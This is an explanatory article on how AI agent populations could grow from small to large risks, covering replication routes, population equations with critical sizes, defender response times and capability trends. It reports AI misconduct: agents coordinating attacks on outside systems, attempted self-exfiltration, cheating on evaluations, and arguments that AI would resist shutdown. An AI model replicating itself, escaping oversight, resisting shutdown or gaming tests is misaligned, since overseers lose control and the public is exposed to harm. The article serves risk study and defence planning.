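# Exponential threat growth from AI systems: why small initial risks may scale quickly into large harms

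## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Exponential threat growth is the idea that AI systems could go from a negligible danger to a severe one quickly, because the factors that make them dangerous reinforce one another. It mostly concerns AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and then act on computers and networks over many steps with little human oversight. One agent on one rented server can do limited harm. But if it can set up a second, and the two can pay for or break into enough machines to run four, the harm one agent can do no longer indicates the size of the problem.

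People put the argument in several ways, but it needs four premises:

1. Some quantity that matters for harm grows in proportion to its own size.
2. The growth lasts long enough to matter.
3. It outpaces the people trying to detect it and respond.
4. Greater size or greater capability brings greater harm.

A skeptic has to knock out only one of them.

People who doubt premise 1 doubt that any loop closes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review backed by 29 national governments, judged in February that loss of control would require AI systems to combine several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments, and that the systems of the time could not do this. An agent that completes all but one of the steps adds no copies, so nothing compounds. But in July, agents at OpenAI shared discoveries about security holes on a message board and attacked outside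 systems together. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, treat that episode as the point where hacking skill, coordination and misaligned goals came together, so the February judgement may underestimate what AI systems can do in the autumn of 2026.

The main objection accepts the loop but rejects premise 2. Money, hardware and vulnerable machines are finite, so growth that depends on them must slow as they run short. In their theory, Crawley and Tanaka assume that compute (the processing hardware and running time that AI systems need), account credentials and recruitable systems never become scarce. This assumption is reasonable for an early phase of growth but doesn't answer the objection for a late one.

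Others deny premise 3 because they expect defenders to catch up. Crawley and Tanaka again assume a constant, with the population losing the same fraction of its members in each interval, whatever its size. They concede that a bigger population may be easier to notice, in which case the fraction lost would rise as the population grew. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, is more pessimistic about the worst case. It warns that if someone released a catastrophically dangerous system that could copy itself and adapt, shutting it down could be extraordinarily difficult. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such systems from public information, describes an uncontrolled agent as a fundamentally new category of threat actor, which suggests that habits defenders formed against human attackers may not work well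 against it.

Premise 4 gets less attention than it should. *The Closing Window* allows that some self-copying systems might spread widely while remaining far from capable of large-scale harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, state that more capable systems create larger-scale risks, but the curves they draw to show it are illustrative and not based on measurements. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) make a better case in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They point out that crude activities such as ransomware, blackmail or paying people to commit crimes could do significant harm if a large population of agents carried them out. On that view, having many copies can be enough for large-scale harm, provided each one does something harmful.

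### Doubling, levelling off and dying out

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate is proportional to its present size. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives the textbook example of an animal population, which changes at a rate equal to the number of animals times the difference between the birth rate and the death rate. While those rates stay constant, each doubling takes the same amount of time, called the doubling time.

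One copy that doubles twenty times becomes 1,048,576 copies. This takes 20 days if the doubling time is one day, and 20 years if it is one year, so exponential growth can be fast or slow. At either speed, much of the time available to respond can pass while the population is still small. After ten doublings there are only 1,024 copies, so an observer who first notices the population then has already lost half the time, even though the population is about a thousandth of its final size. The last doubling alone adds 524,288 copies, half the total.

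The reproduction number, a term from epidemiology, is the average number of new copies that each existing copy produces before it stops running. At 2, the population doubles each generation, so one copy becomes about a million in twenty generations. At 1.1, reaching a million takes about 145 generations. At 0.9, a population of 1,000 falls to about 350 in ten generations and keeps falling. A modest change in how often copies succeed, or in how fast defenders remove them, can therefore determine whether the population grows or dies out. Converting generations into days also requires knowing how long each generation takes.

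Real populations do not grow without limit. Logistic growth starts out nearly exponential and levels off at the carrying capacity, the largest population that the available resources can sustain. Ord explains that the equation has an extra term, for an effect like overcrowding, which is tiny at first and later dominates. Suppose the carrying capacity is a million copies. The population grows at 99.9% of its unchecked rate at 1,000 copies, 90% at 100,000 and 50% at 500,000. Anyone watching the first ten doublings would have great trouble telling this curve from one with a ceiling a thousand times higher. A run of steady doublings is therefore weak evidence that premise 2 holds, and the existence of a ceiling is equally weak evidence against it, since the ceiling may lie far above the level at which serious harm begins.

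Some self-feeding processes grow more slowly than exponentially even at the start, because doubling the quantity less than doubles the rate at which it rises. In Ord's example, the rate is proportional to the square root of the quantity, which produces quadratic growth. The quantity rises faster and faster, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

The "Rogue Replication Timeline", a May 2025 scenario for *AI 2027*, gives figures for the fast version of the claim. In the scenario, the first self-replicating AI systems outside human control appear in mid-2026 and reach about 100,000 instances by November and about a million in early 2027. Growing from one instance to 100,000 in five months takes nearly seventeen doublings, or one about every nine days. In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka described population takeoff as something nobody had yet observed.

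### Capability, copies and resources

Three quantities are supposed to compound: capability, the number of copies running, and resources, meaning money, compute and access to other people's machines and accounts. Capability is how difficult a task a system can carry out. Researchers often express it as a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

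The most direct link is from resources to copies, because every running copy needs compute, which must be bought or stolen. Copies add to those resources if they can earn or steal more than they cost to run. Kinniment and colleagues mention freelance work and cybercrime as sources of income. Some agents already earn money, at least on a small scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and officials helped draw up, cites projects in which agents earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. More capable copies can earn more or break into more systems. They can also copy themselves more reliably, since setting up a working system on an unfamiliar machine takes technical skill.

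The idea that threats escalate in kind as well as in number rests mainly on the return path from copies and resources to capability. Kinniment and colleagues imagine thousands or millions of copies with years of running time. These copies could spend their money on more copies or faster computation. They could also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen material), write better scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools), and possibly train a more advanced successor. Crawley and Tanaka add a route that doesn't require improving the model. If agents divide up a search and share what they find, a large group may succeed at a break-in where a small one would fail. From this they derive a critical population size, below which a population declines and above which it grows.

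Each of these links can be weak. An agent that earns less than it spends on servers shrinks the population. Money spent on training a successor cannot also pay for copies, so the three quantities compete as well as help one another. A thousand agents are not a thousand times as useful as one if they repeat each other's work, and Crawley and Tanaka note that their assumption about pooled effort can fail when communication or checking results becomes a bottleneck. The case for compounding is strongest where one resource is cheap and plentiful, as stolen compute might be for a while, and weakest where every new copy must cover its own costs from the first day.

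### How an AI population gains members

Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up further working copies of itself, or of another model, without human help. Under the strict definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the agent must deploy a complete and functional replica, with its model weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines. (Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training; whoever has them can run a copy.) Crawley and Tanaka count more broadly. Their AI population is the set of active AI systems that can each help to add more members, whether or not they are copies of one another. Weights stored on a hacked server do not count until a system is running there and can contribute to the next attempt to add members. A controller with a dozen subagents counts as one member if they act as one system.

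On this broader count, a population can grow in at least four ways. One is for an agent to copy weights to new hardware. To copy its own weights, it has to get them out of its developer's environment, a step known as self-exfiltration. It can instead download and run an open-weight model, one whose weights are available to anyone. This avoids self-exfiltration, which might look like the hardest step, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones in quality. Criminals have long hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and Crawley and Tanaka see this as a precedent for agents hijacking computers to run more agents.

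An agent can also run more instances without moving the weights, by using a paid or stolen account. All it needs is an API key, the credential that lets a program send work to a model on a company's servers. This is technically much easier than moving a large model, but the provider stays in control. If it notices, it can cancel the key and stop every instance that uses it at once.

Recruitment is different again, because the new member is already running and somebody else is paying for it. Crawley and Tanaka count the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as recruitment because agents drew other running agents into a joint effort.

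Finally, a threat may spread as text alone. Agents read web pages, emails and messages from other agents, and an attacker can hide instructions there for the agents to follow, a technique called prompt injection. If the instructions include passing themselves on, they can move from system to system without anyone copying a model. Text is easy to copy and needs no new hardware. But the instructions work only on running systems that read and follow them, so a developer who trains one popular model to ignore them could protect many systems at once.

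The population also loses members when they use up their budgets, lose access to an account, or are found and shut down by defenders. One successful replication is therefore poor evidence that the population is growing, because growth requires additions to exceed losses repeatedly.

### Ability, inclination and who starts it

Capability is whether a system can do something, and propensity is whether it tends to do it unprompted. Evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other, so Kinniment and colleagues took care to separate them. The models they tested were trained to refuse unethical requests. When an agent refused a step, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence announcing a plan to go ahead. In one run of a phishing task, the overseer did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. The results therefore measure what the agents could do when their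 refusals were overridden.

How much a model's propensity to replicate matters depends on who starts the process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes a person who deliberately releases a self-replicating agent from an agent that replicates on its own initiative. In a deliberate release, the person supplies the goal and can choose a model without safeguards, so success depends almost entirely on the model's capability. The paper suggests that even attackers with few resources may soon be able to do this. An agent acting on its own also needs a reason to replicate that persists over many steps. Current systems may not have one, although the paper notes that frontier agents have attempted self-exfiltration and self-replication in controlled evaluations. The good behavior of today's models is therefore some reason to doubt the risk of accidental escape,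 but very little reason to doubt the risk from a criminal with an open-weight model.

### Origins

The oldest part of the argument concerns capability alone. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which he imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. No one did, so he was wrong about the timing, but the mechanism remains untested. Good gave no reason why each improvement should come as easily as the last, and the dispute over diminishing returns is about whether it would. Eliezer Yudkowsky later described the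 process as a kind of investment, in which a system reinvests its intelligence in producing more intelligence.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro introduced copying and resource acquisition to the argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". The reasoning does not depend on hostile goals. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of a talk from March 2008, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. A capable enough robot would resist being switched off because it could then win no more games. It would try to steal resources because space, time, energy and matter help with almost any aim, and it would break into other machines and copy itself. This is an argument about propensity,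 and its strength depends on how well AI systems fit its assumption that they always pick the action most likely to achieve a fixed goal. Language models that answer a request and stop fit this assumption poorly, while agents that pursue an objective for days fit it better.

Kinniment and colleagues, at the testing organization now called METR, made these ideas measurable. They defined autonomous replication and adaptation as a model's ability to do four things without help: make money, use it to get more computing power, install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems and improve them, and recognize when a strategy is failing and switch to another. They left escape from the developer out of the definition so that the threshold would still be informative if someone had already leaked or stolen the weights.

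They then built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each twelve tasks. These ranged from finding a password in a file system to setting up an open-source model on a cloud server and phishing a university student (a volunteer) for login details. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run described above, the agent made a sensible plan, but then researched a different person with the same name and based its email on that person's biography. The team concluded that these agents were far from capable of replicating in the wild, but warned that the tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models.

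The models are long out of date, but the definition spread. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) calls self-replication an essential step in this threat model, and notes that Kinniment and colleagues used their twelve tasks to test the component skills rather than replication from end to end. It also describes a variant from Anthropic that puts more weight on offense and tests whether a model can make meaningful progress toward accumulating resources, exploiting security holes, deceiving people and surviving when no human steps in to stop it.

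## Models of how a population of AI agents grows or dies out

Crawley and Tanaka start with an equation that sets additions against losses for agents that each work alone:

τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

N is the number of agents running, and dN/dt is its rate of change. τ (tau) is the average time an agent's attempt to add more agents takes, and q is the probability that the attempt succeeds. κ (kappa) is the average number of new agents a successful attempt adds. μ (mu) is the fraction of existing agents that the population loses in a time τ.

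In each interval of length τ, N agents make N attempts, each with success probability q. If each success adds κ agents and a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost, the population gains κqN agents on average and loses μN. The growth rate is therefore (κq − μ)/τ, and the population grows only if q is above μ/κ. For example, if each success adds one agent and a fifth of the agents disappear in each interval, q must be above 20% for the population to grow. The population's size doesn't affect its growth rate, because gains and losses are both proportional to N. At a success probability of 10%, populations of ten agents and ten thousand agents both shrink by about 10% per interval.

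The doubling time is about 0.69τ/(κq − μ), which is very sensitive to skill near the threshold. If an interval lasts a day, the population takes five weeks to double at a success probability of 22% and one week at 30%. A model upgrade that looks minor on a test could shorten the doubling time by that much.

The threshold is also the point where the reproduction number equals 1. An agent lasts 1/μ intervals on average and adds κq agents in each, so its reproduction number is κq/μ. At a success probability of 30%, this number is 1.5.

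### Dying out by chance

The equation describes averages, and a small population can die out even when its average growth is positive. A single agent, for example, may disappear before its first success. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*, a study of epidemics, gives the standard estimate for one initial case. The chance of a major outbreak is zero if the reproduction number R is 1 or less, and 1 − 1/R if it is higher. At R = 1.5, a single agent would have a one-in-three chance of founding a lasting population. The chance that ten agents would all fail is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. A single escaped agent may therefore well die out by chance, but a criminal who launches a hundred is very unlikely to lose them all that way.

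The exact chance of extinction depends on how the number of additions varies from member to member. According to *Emergence failure of early epidemics*, the 1/R result applies when each member adds others at a constant rate until it is removed. If the number of additions per member instead follows a Poisson distribution, which is less spread out, the chance of extinction at R = 1.5 falls from 67% to about 42%.

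More uneven spread makes a population more likely to die out early. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked an attack spreading between agents through shared material. Of the agents infected by time step 30, 43% infected no others, although about 20 steps remained. The most infectious 20% caused 62% of the spread. These agents were passing on an infection rather than setting up new copies, but break-ins could easily be as uneven. Suppose each agent attempts one break-in per interval, one attempt in a hundred succeeds and opens a cluster with room for 50 agents, and the population loses 20% of its members per interval. The reproduction number is 2.5, but a lone agent's line dies out more than 95% of the time because each agent is twenty times as likely to disappear as to succeed in any interval.

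All these estimates treat the founders as independent. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which adapts epidemic models to unsafe behavior spreading among agents, warns that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster. Ten agents running on one stolen API key would all lose access if the key were revoked, so their chance of survival is closer to that of one founder than of ten independent ones.

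### Agents that work together

In Crawley and Tanaka's second model, the agents make one joint attempt per interval. It succeeds with probability p(N), which rises with the number of agents, and a success adds κN agents on average. The reasoning is that one discovery, such as a flaw in widely used software, may let every agent set up new ones in parallel. The equation becomes:

τ × dN/dt = N × (κp(N) − μ)

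They derive p(N) by treating the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper multiplies the work by a branching factor B. They also assume that each small increase in depth resolves the same fraction of the cases that are still failing, at a rate ρ (rho). So the chance of failure falls exponentially with depth, but depth grows only with the logarithm of the work. Together these give a chance of failure that falls as a power of the work done. If the useful work is proportional to the number of agents, then:

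p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success probability that testers measured with a reference group of N_ref agents. The exponent β = ρ/ln B is the collaboration gain. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

Growth again requires the success probability to exceed μ/κ, now called p_crit. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit and solving for N gives the critical population size:

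N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

In the main example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to grow, and β is 0.035. The fraction is 0.90/0.80 = 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives about 463 agents. The population shrinks below that number and grows above it, even though each agent's skill is the same. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. The formula requires κ to be larger than μ, because otherwise losses would equal or exceed additions even if every attempt succeeded.

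A population that crosses the threshold can still grow slowly at first. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, a population of 1,000 agents in this example has a success probability of about 22%, and at that rate would take about 33 intervals to double. At 10,000 agents, doubling would take 8.5 intervals. Growth is faster than exponential because the doubling time keeps shrinking. How much time this leaves defenders depends on the length of an interval, which could be an hour or a week.

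Chance also matters more when the agents make a single joint attempt, because the results of many independent attempts would average out in a large population. Taken literally, the same values mean that a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. At a success probability of 25%, the average population grows by 5% per interval. But a typical run has one success every four intervals, which multiplies the population by 1.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.92, so it shrinks. A few lucky runs account for the growth in the average. A typical run grows only if the success probability is above about 27.5%, which in this example takes about 7,800 agents instead of 463. The gap is much smaller if each success adds fewer agents, or if a large population splits into groups that make separate attempts.

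### What the threshold can and cannot predict

Raising β from 0.035 to 0.07 lowers the critical size from 463 agents to about 86, because β sets how much each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure. At 0.035, each doubling removes 2.4% of the remaining chance of failure, and a population of 16 agents needs nearly five doublings to reach the threshold. At 0.07, each doubling removes 4.7%, so half as many are enough.

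The other inputs matter about as much. Suppose testers run 100 trials with 16 agents and record ten successes. The standard error is three percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 7% or 13%, which would put the threshold at about 1,180 or 176 agents, even with β known exactly. If defenders removed enough agents that growth needed a success probability of 25% instead of 20%, the threshold would rise from 463 to about 2,930. A modest improvement in removing agents could therefore keep a much larger population below its threshold.

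Such a formula can't be used to certify that 300 agents are safe and 600 are not. Crawley and Tanaka call it a toy theory and say it does not establish whether any current population is near a threshold. The model does show that if success improves with numbers, a failed test with a few agents is weak evidence about a few thousand. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability*, which models pools of cooperative and uncooperative AI systems, handles uncertainty more usefully. It draws the unknown values at random many times and plots the range that contains 85% of the outcomes. It would be better to report a critical population size as a range too.

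### Evidence that larger groups succeed more often

The published evidence on cyber tasks covers groups of at most 16 agents. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of that model family, includes results on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known software vulnerability. The flagship model scored 71.2%, and a setting that runs four agents in parallel by default scored 74.3%. Using four agents instead of one reduced the failure rate by about a tenth. The company's charts also include results for groups of 16.

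Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to the results for one, four and 16 agents, separately for each of five settings of reasoning effort. On SEC-Bench Pro, they got values of β between 0.025 and 0.069, which give thresholds from about 1,780 agents down to 88 in the worked example. Each fit uses only three points, and OpenAI reported neither the number of trials nor the error, so many other curves would fit equally well and give very different predictions for a thousand agents. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, β ranged from 0.113 to 0.328. Collaboration gain therefore depends on the task, and nobody has measured it for adding agents.

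The best evidence on larger groups comes from software engineering. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, had groups of agents rebuild existing programs from scratch in six hours without internet access. The agents had no manager and claimed their own subtasks, posted findings for the others to read, and merged finished work into a common code base. Across five very hard programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.31% with one agent to 20.68% with eight, 26.52% with 32 and 28.78% with 128. On one of these programs, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128 and 55.06% with 1,024.

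Fitting the same power law to the endpoints of these results gives a β of about 0.026 for the five programs and 0.056 for pandoc, close to the range for the cyber test. This agreement gives some support for the shape of the curve, but it is much weaker evidence about replication, because the share of tests passed gives credit for partial success. A document converter that half works has some value, but an agent that gets halfway through a break-in adds nothing to the population.

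Neither experiment measured replication. To add a member to the population, agents must find a target, gain access, obtain a model and the hardware to run it, install everything and keep it running until the new agent can contribute to the next attempt. An exploit for a known flaw covers one of these steps, and rebuilding a document converter covers none of them directly. Separate laboratory tests have measured how often agents complete all of these steps, but a rate for one agent or a few does not show how p(N) changes with population size.

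### Whether effort really adds up

The 463-agent figure is based on the assumption that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work, but real groups often fall short of that. In Crawley and Tanaka's pooled fit for SEC-Bench Pro, 16 agents produced only about 4.5 times as much text as one agent. Text is a crude measure of work, though, and some of it may be repetition.

Larger teams of agents can do worse than smaller ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave teams of agents running a mid-sized model long tasks such as optimizing code for graphics chips and writing formal proofs. On all four tasks where they ran very large teams, scores were lower with 100 agents than with 64. On two of these tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents who never communicated. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)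 found a similar pattern with GPT-5-mini. Counting tasks solved at least once in three runs, a single agent solved 38 of 89, a medium-sized system solved 47, and the largest solved 39.

Some causes of poor coordination look easy to fix. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested 11 models on tasks that each could do alone and found that they did worse in pairs, but simple changes to the prompts reduced the loss. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found that several capable models withheld information from other agents even though sharing had no downside for them and their instructions told them to help. Small incentives to share helped. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) ran over a thousand agent sessions at once to speed up code for graphics chips. At one point the processors were only about 13% busy while agents queued to use them. A restart with better queuing and other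 changes increased the number of solutions evaluated per hour by a factor of 3.6 on the same hardware. Poor coordination today is therefore weak evidence that the next generation of agents will coordinate poorly.

Crawley and Tanaka work out what three kinds of imperfect pooling would do to their example:

- If useful work grows as the 0.72 power of the number of agents, the critical size rises from 463 to about 1,714.
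- If work levels off because of a bottleneck, on a scale they set at 1,500 agents, the critical size is about 550. But if β is below roughly 0.026, no population of any size grows.
- If extra agents get in each other's way beyond 1,500, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 agents, and not at all if β is below roughly 0.033.

Two of the five values of β fitted to the cyber test are below 0.033, and one is below 0.026. On the existing data, it is therefore as plausible that no threshold exists as that the threshold is a few hundred.

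Congestion is a doubtful safeguard, though, because a large population can split into teams. Wang and colleagues found that ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Splitting up could greatly lower the threshold if the teams' luck were independent. Suppose groups of 16 each succeed 10% of the time, and any group that succeeds shares the method with all the others. Two groups would find a way in 19% of the time and three groups 27%, so growth would start with 48 agents instead of 463. The gains are much smaller under the power law, which assumes that a target that resists the first attempts tends to resist later ones. That seems right for copies of one model attacking the same well-defended system, but less so for agents that can try thousands of different systems, some of them unpatched. Knowing which case is closer to reality matters more than estimating β to two decimal places.

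### Losses that change with size

The model assumes a constant loss fraction for simplicity, but the real fraction could rise or fall as the population grows. It would rise if larger populations were easier to detect. In the worked example with κ = 1, doubling the population from 463 raises the success probability by only 1.9 percentage points. If better detection raised the loss fraction by two percentage points for every doubling beyond that size, additions would never overtake losses, so even a weak link between size and detection would cancel the benefit of collaboration.

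But the fraction of agents shut down can also fall as the population grows, because defenders have limited staff. A team that can shut down at most 50 agents per interval removes 10% of a population of 500 but only 1% of a population of 5,000. Suppose agents working alone add 5% to their number in each interval and this team is their only source of losses. The population then shrinks if it is below 1,000 and grows if it is above 1,000. This critical size comes entirely from the limit on the defenders' capacity, since the agents don't collaborate. Automated defenses that expand with the attack would remove the threshold, but it would remain if an analyst had to examine each case.

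### A ceiling on resources

The simplest way to build the objection that resources run out into the model is to let each success add fewer agents as the population fills the available space. Let K be the number of agents that all obtainable machines could run at once, and replace κ with κ0(1 − N/K), where κ0 is its value when the population is tiny. With the success probability held at p, growth stops when κ0p(1 − N/K) equals μ, which happens at:

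N = K × (1 − μ/(κ0p))

This is the carrying capacity, which is below K because the population keeps losing members and needs free machines to replace them. *AgentWorm* (2026), which models a self-spreading attack on AI agents, derives a formula of the same form for the number of agents that remain infected, with the recovery rate divided by the infection rate in place of μ/(κ0p).

Suppose there is room for a million agents, κ0 is 1, the success probability is 40% and the loss fraction is 20%. The population then levels off at 500,000. If defenders raise the loss fraction to 30%, it levels off at 250,000, and at 40% it cannot grow. Early growth is still nearly exponential, so the ceiling limits the eventual damage but gives defenders no extra time at the start.

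Collaboration changes this conclusion, because agents that need large numbers to succeed may run out of room before they reach them. In the 463-agent example, suppose only 10,000 agents could ever run. As the population grows, its success probability rises slowly, but not enough to make up for each success adding fewer agents. The population therefore shrinks at every size, even though the ceiling is more than twenty times the supposed threshold. If there is room for a million agents, scarcity barely changes the threshold. The resource objection is therefore stronger against weak agents that depend on numbers than against agents that can each replicate reliably alone. The actual ceiling depends on money and hardware.

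### How much a slow response costs

Suppose defenders notice a population when it has n copies, need a time L to respond, and then remove every copy at once. If the population doubles every T until then, its final size is:

final size = n × 2^(L/T)

The table shows this when detection happens at 100 copies and the response takes seven days. The last two columns use logistic growth, in which the population levels off at a ceiling.

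| Doubling time | Doublings in seven days | Final size, no ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 168 | 3.7 × 10^52 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 days | 4.7 | 2,540 | 2,534 | 2,042 |
| Five days | 1.4 | 264 | 264 | 260 |

Without a ceiling, the population in the first row would grow to a physically impossible size, so the ceiling determines the outcome. With a ceiling of a million, the population passes half a million about 13 hours after detection and reaches 99% of the ceiling after about 20 hours. There is almost no growth in the remaining six days of the response. In the slower cases the ceiling hardly matters, because the response arrives first. For a seven-day response, a ceiling of a million becomes the main limit only if the doubling time is shorter than about 13 hours, and a ceiling of 10,000 only if it is shorter than about 25 hours.

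How much a given improvement in defense helps therefore depends on how fast the population doubles. With a doubling time of 1.5 days, cutting the response time from seven days to three and a half reduces the final population from 2,540 to about 500. With a doubling time of one hour, the same cut makes no difference. Detecting the population at ten copies instead of 100 means detecting it a little over three doublings earlier, which is five days with the 1.5-day doubling time and just over three hours with the one-hour doubling time.

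Assuming that every copy is removed at once favors the defenders. If they find copies gradually, they must remove them faster than new ones appear. Just to keep the population level, they must shut down about 13% of the copies per day when the doubling time is five days, 37% per day when it is 1.5 days, and half of them every hour when it is one hour, in addition to any losses already occurring. The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If agents become more effective in larger groups, the doubling time shrinks during the response, and the formula gives too low a number.

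### Testing and deploying larger populations in steps

Crawley and Tanaka use their model to propose two practices for developers. In the first, which they call ecological red teaming, developers would test whether a group of agents can increase its own numbers and measure how the success rate changes with the size of the group. They would also estimate κ from how many agents a typical haul of computing power could run, and μ from how quickly defenders shut down unauthorized agents. In the second, population pacing, developers would increase the number of agents in steps, keep each deployment below the estimated critical size, and repeat the estimate for every new generation of models. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem but has published results on cyber tasks for at most 16. The largest known deployment is therefore more than 600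 times the size of the largest published test.

The proposal is sensible, but the tests would be expensive. In the worked example, going from 16 agents to 32 raises the success rate from 10% to about 12.2%. Detecting a difference this small by the usual statistical standards takes around 3,300 trials at each size. Comparing 16 agents with 256 takes only about 270 trials at each size, because the expected difference is much larger. But each trial of the larger group involves 256 agents, and the comparison skips the sizes in between, where a threshold might be. Using partial scores, such as how many steps of a break-in a group completes, would take fewer trials, but the scores are useful only if they predict full success.

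Keeping the test safe is harder, because finding the critical size requires running a group close to that size, with agents that are trying to break into systems and start more agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were coordinating from inside OpenAI's own infrastructure, so a developer can't assume that such a test will stay contained. Testers could reduce the danger by measuring additions and losses separately. They could have a group attack simulated targets without being able to start new agents, then calculate whether its successes would have outpaced its losses.

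## Growth in capability: measured trends and models of AI improving AI

The population models hold each agent's skill constant, but developers release better AI models every few months, and every agent that switches to a new one becomes more likely to succeed. How fast AI models improve therefore affects how long a population stays below its threshold.

Fast improvement doesn't by itself support premise 1, because capability can grow exponentially without AI improving AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff numbers at the leading laboratories doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. Inputs that multiply at a steady rate could produce exponential progress even if AI systems contributed nothing to research, so we need evidence beyond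 capability trends to tell whether AI is driving the progress.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times or estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, then has the model attempt each one several times. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human completion time, and the 50% time horizon is the completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon does not measure how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish these tasks much faster than people do.

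In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 |

The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. It is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. Those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 per year. Getting from 320 minutes to a working month of 167 hours requires five doublings, which would take 32 months at the slowest of these rates and less than 15 at the fastest. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older task set, it was 165 days since 2023.

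The horizon of any single model is much less certain than the trend. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, but it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Most of that difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks. Human timings exist for only five of the 31 tasks that METR believes take eight hours or more, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. Correcting for errors in task length might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

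These errors matter less for the trend because it covers a wide range. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold, or nearly eight doublings. If the latest value were twice as high as it should be, the horizon would still have doubled nearly seven times.

Since the spring of 2026 the measure has been running out of hard tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) got three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated:

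- Counting cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400.
- Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

METR called none of them robust. Time horizons therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down over the summer of 2026.

The measure also covers a narrow range of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. An agent trying to replicate itself might easily write an exploit but then fail to open a cloud account through a website.

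### Scales and S-curves

Time horizons look exponential partly because they measure difficulty in minutes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score that has no such unit. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, so if compute doubles at regular intervals, the index rises in a straight line. But in their own model they define capability as e raised to the power of the index, and on that scale the same progress is exponential. Both scales rank AI models in the same order, so neither is more correct.

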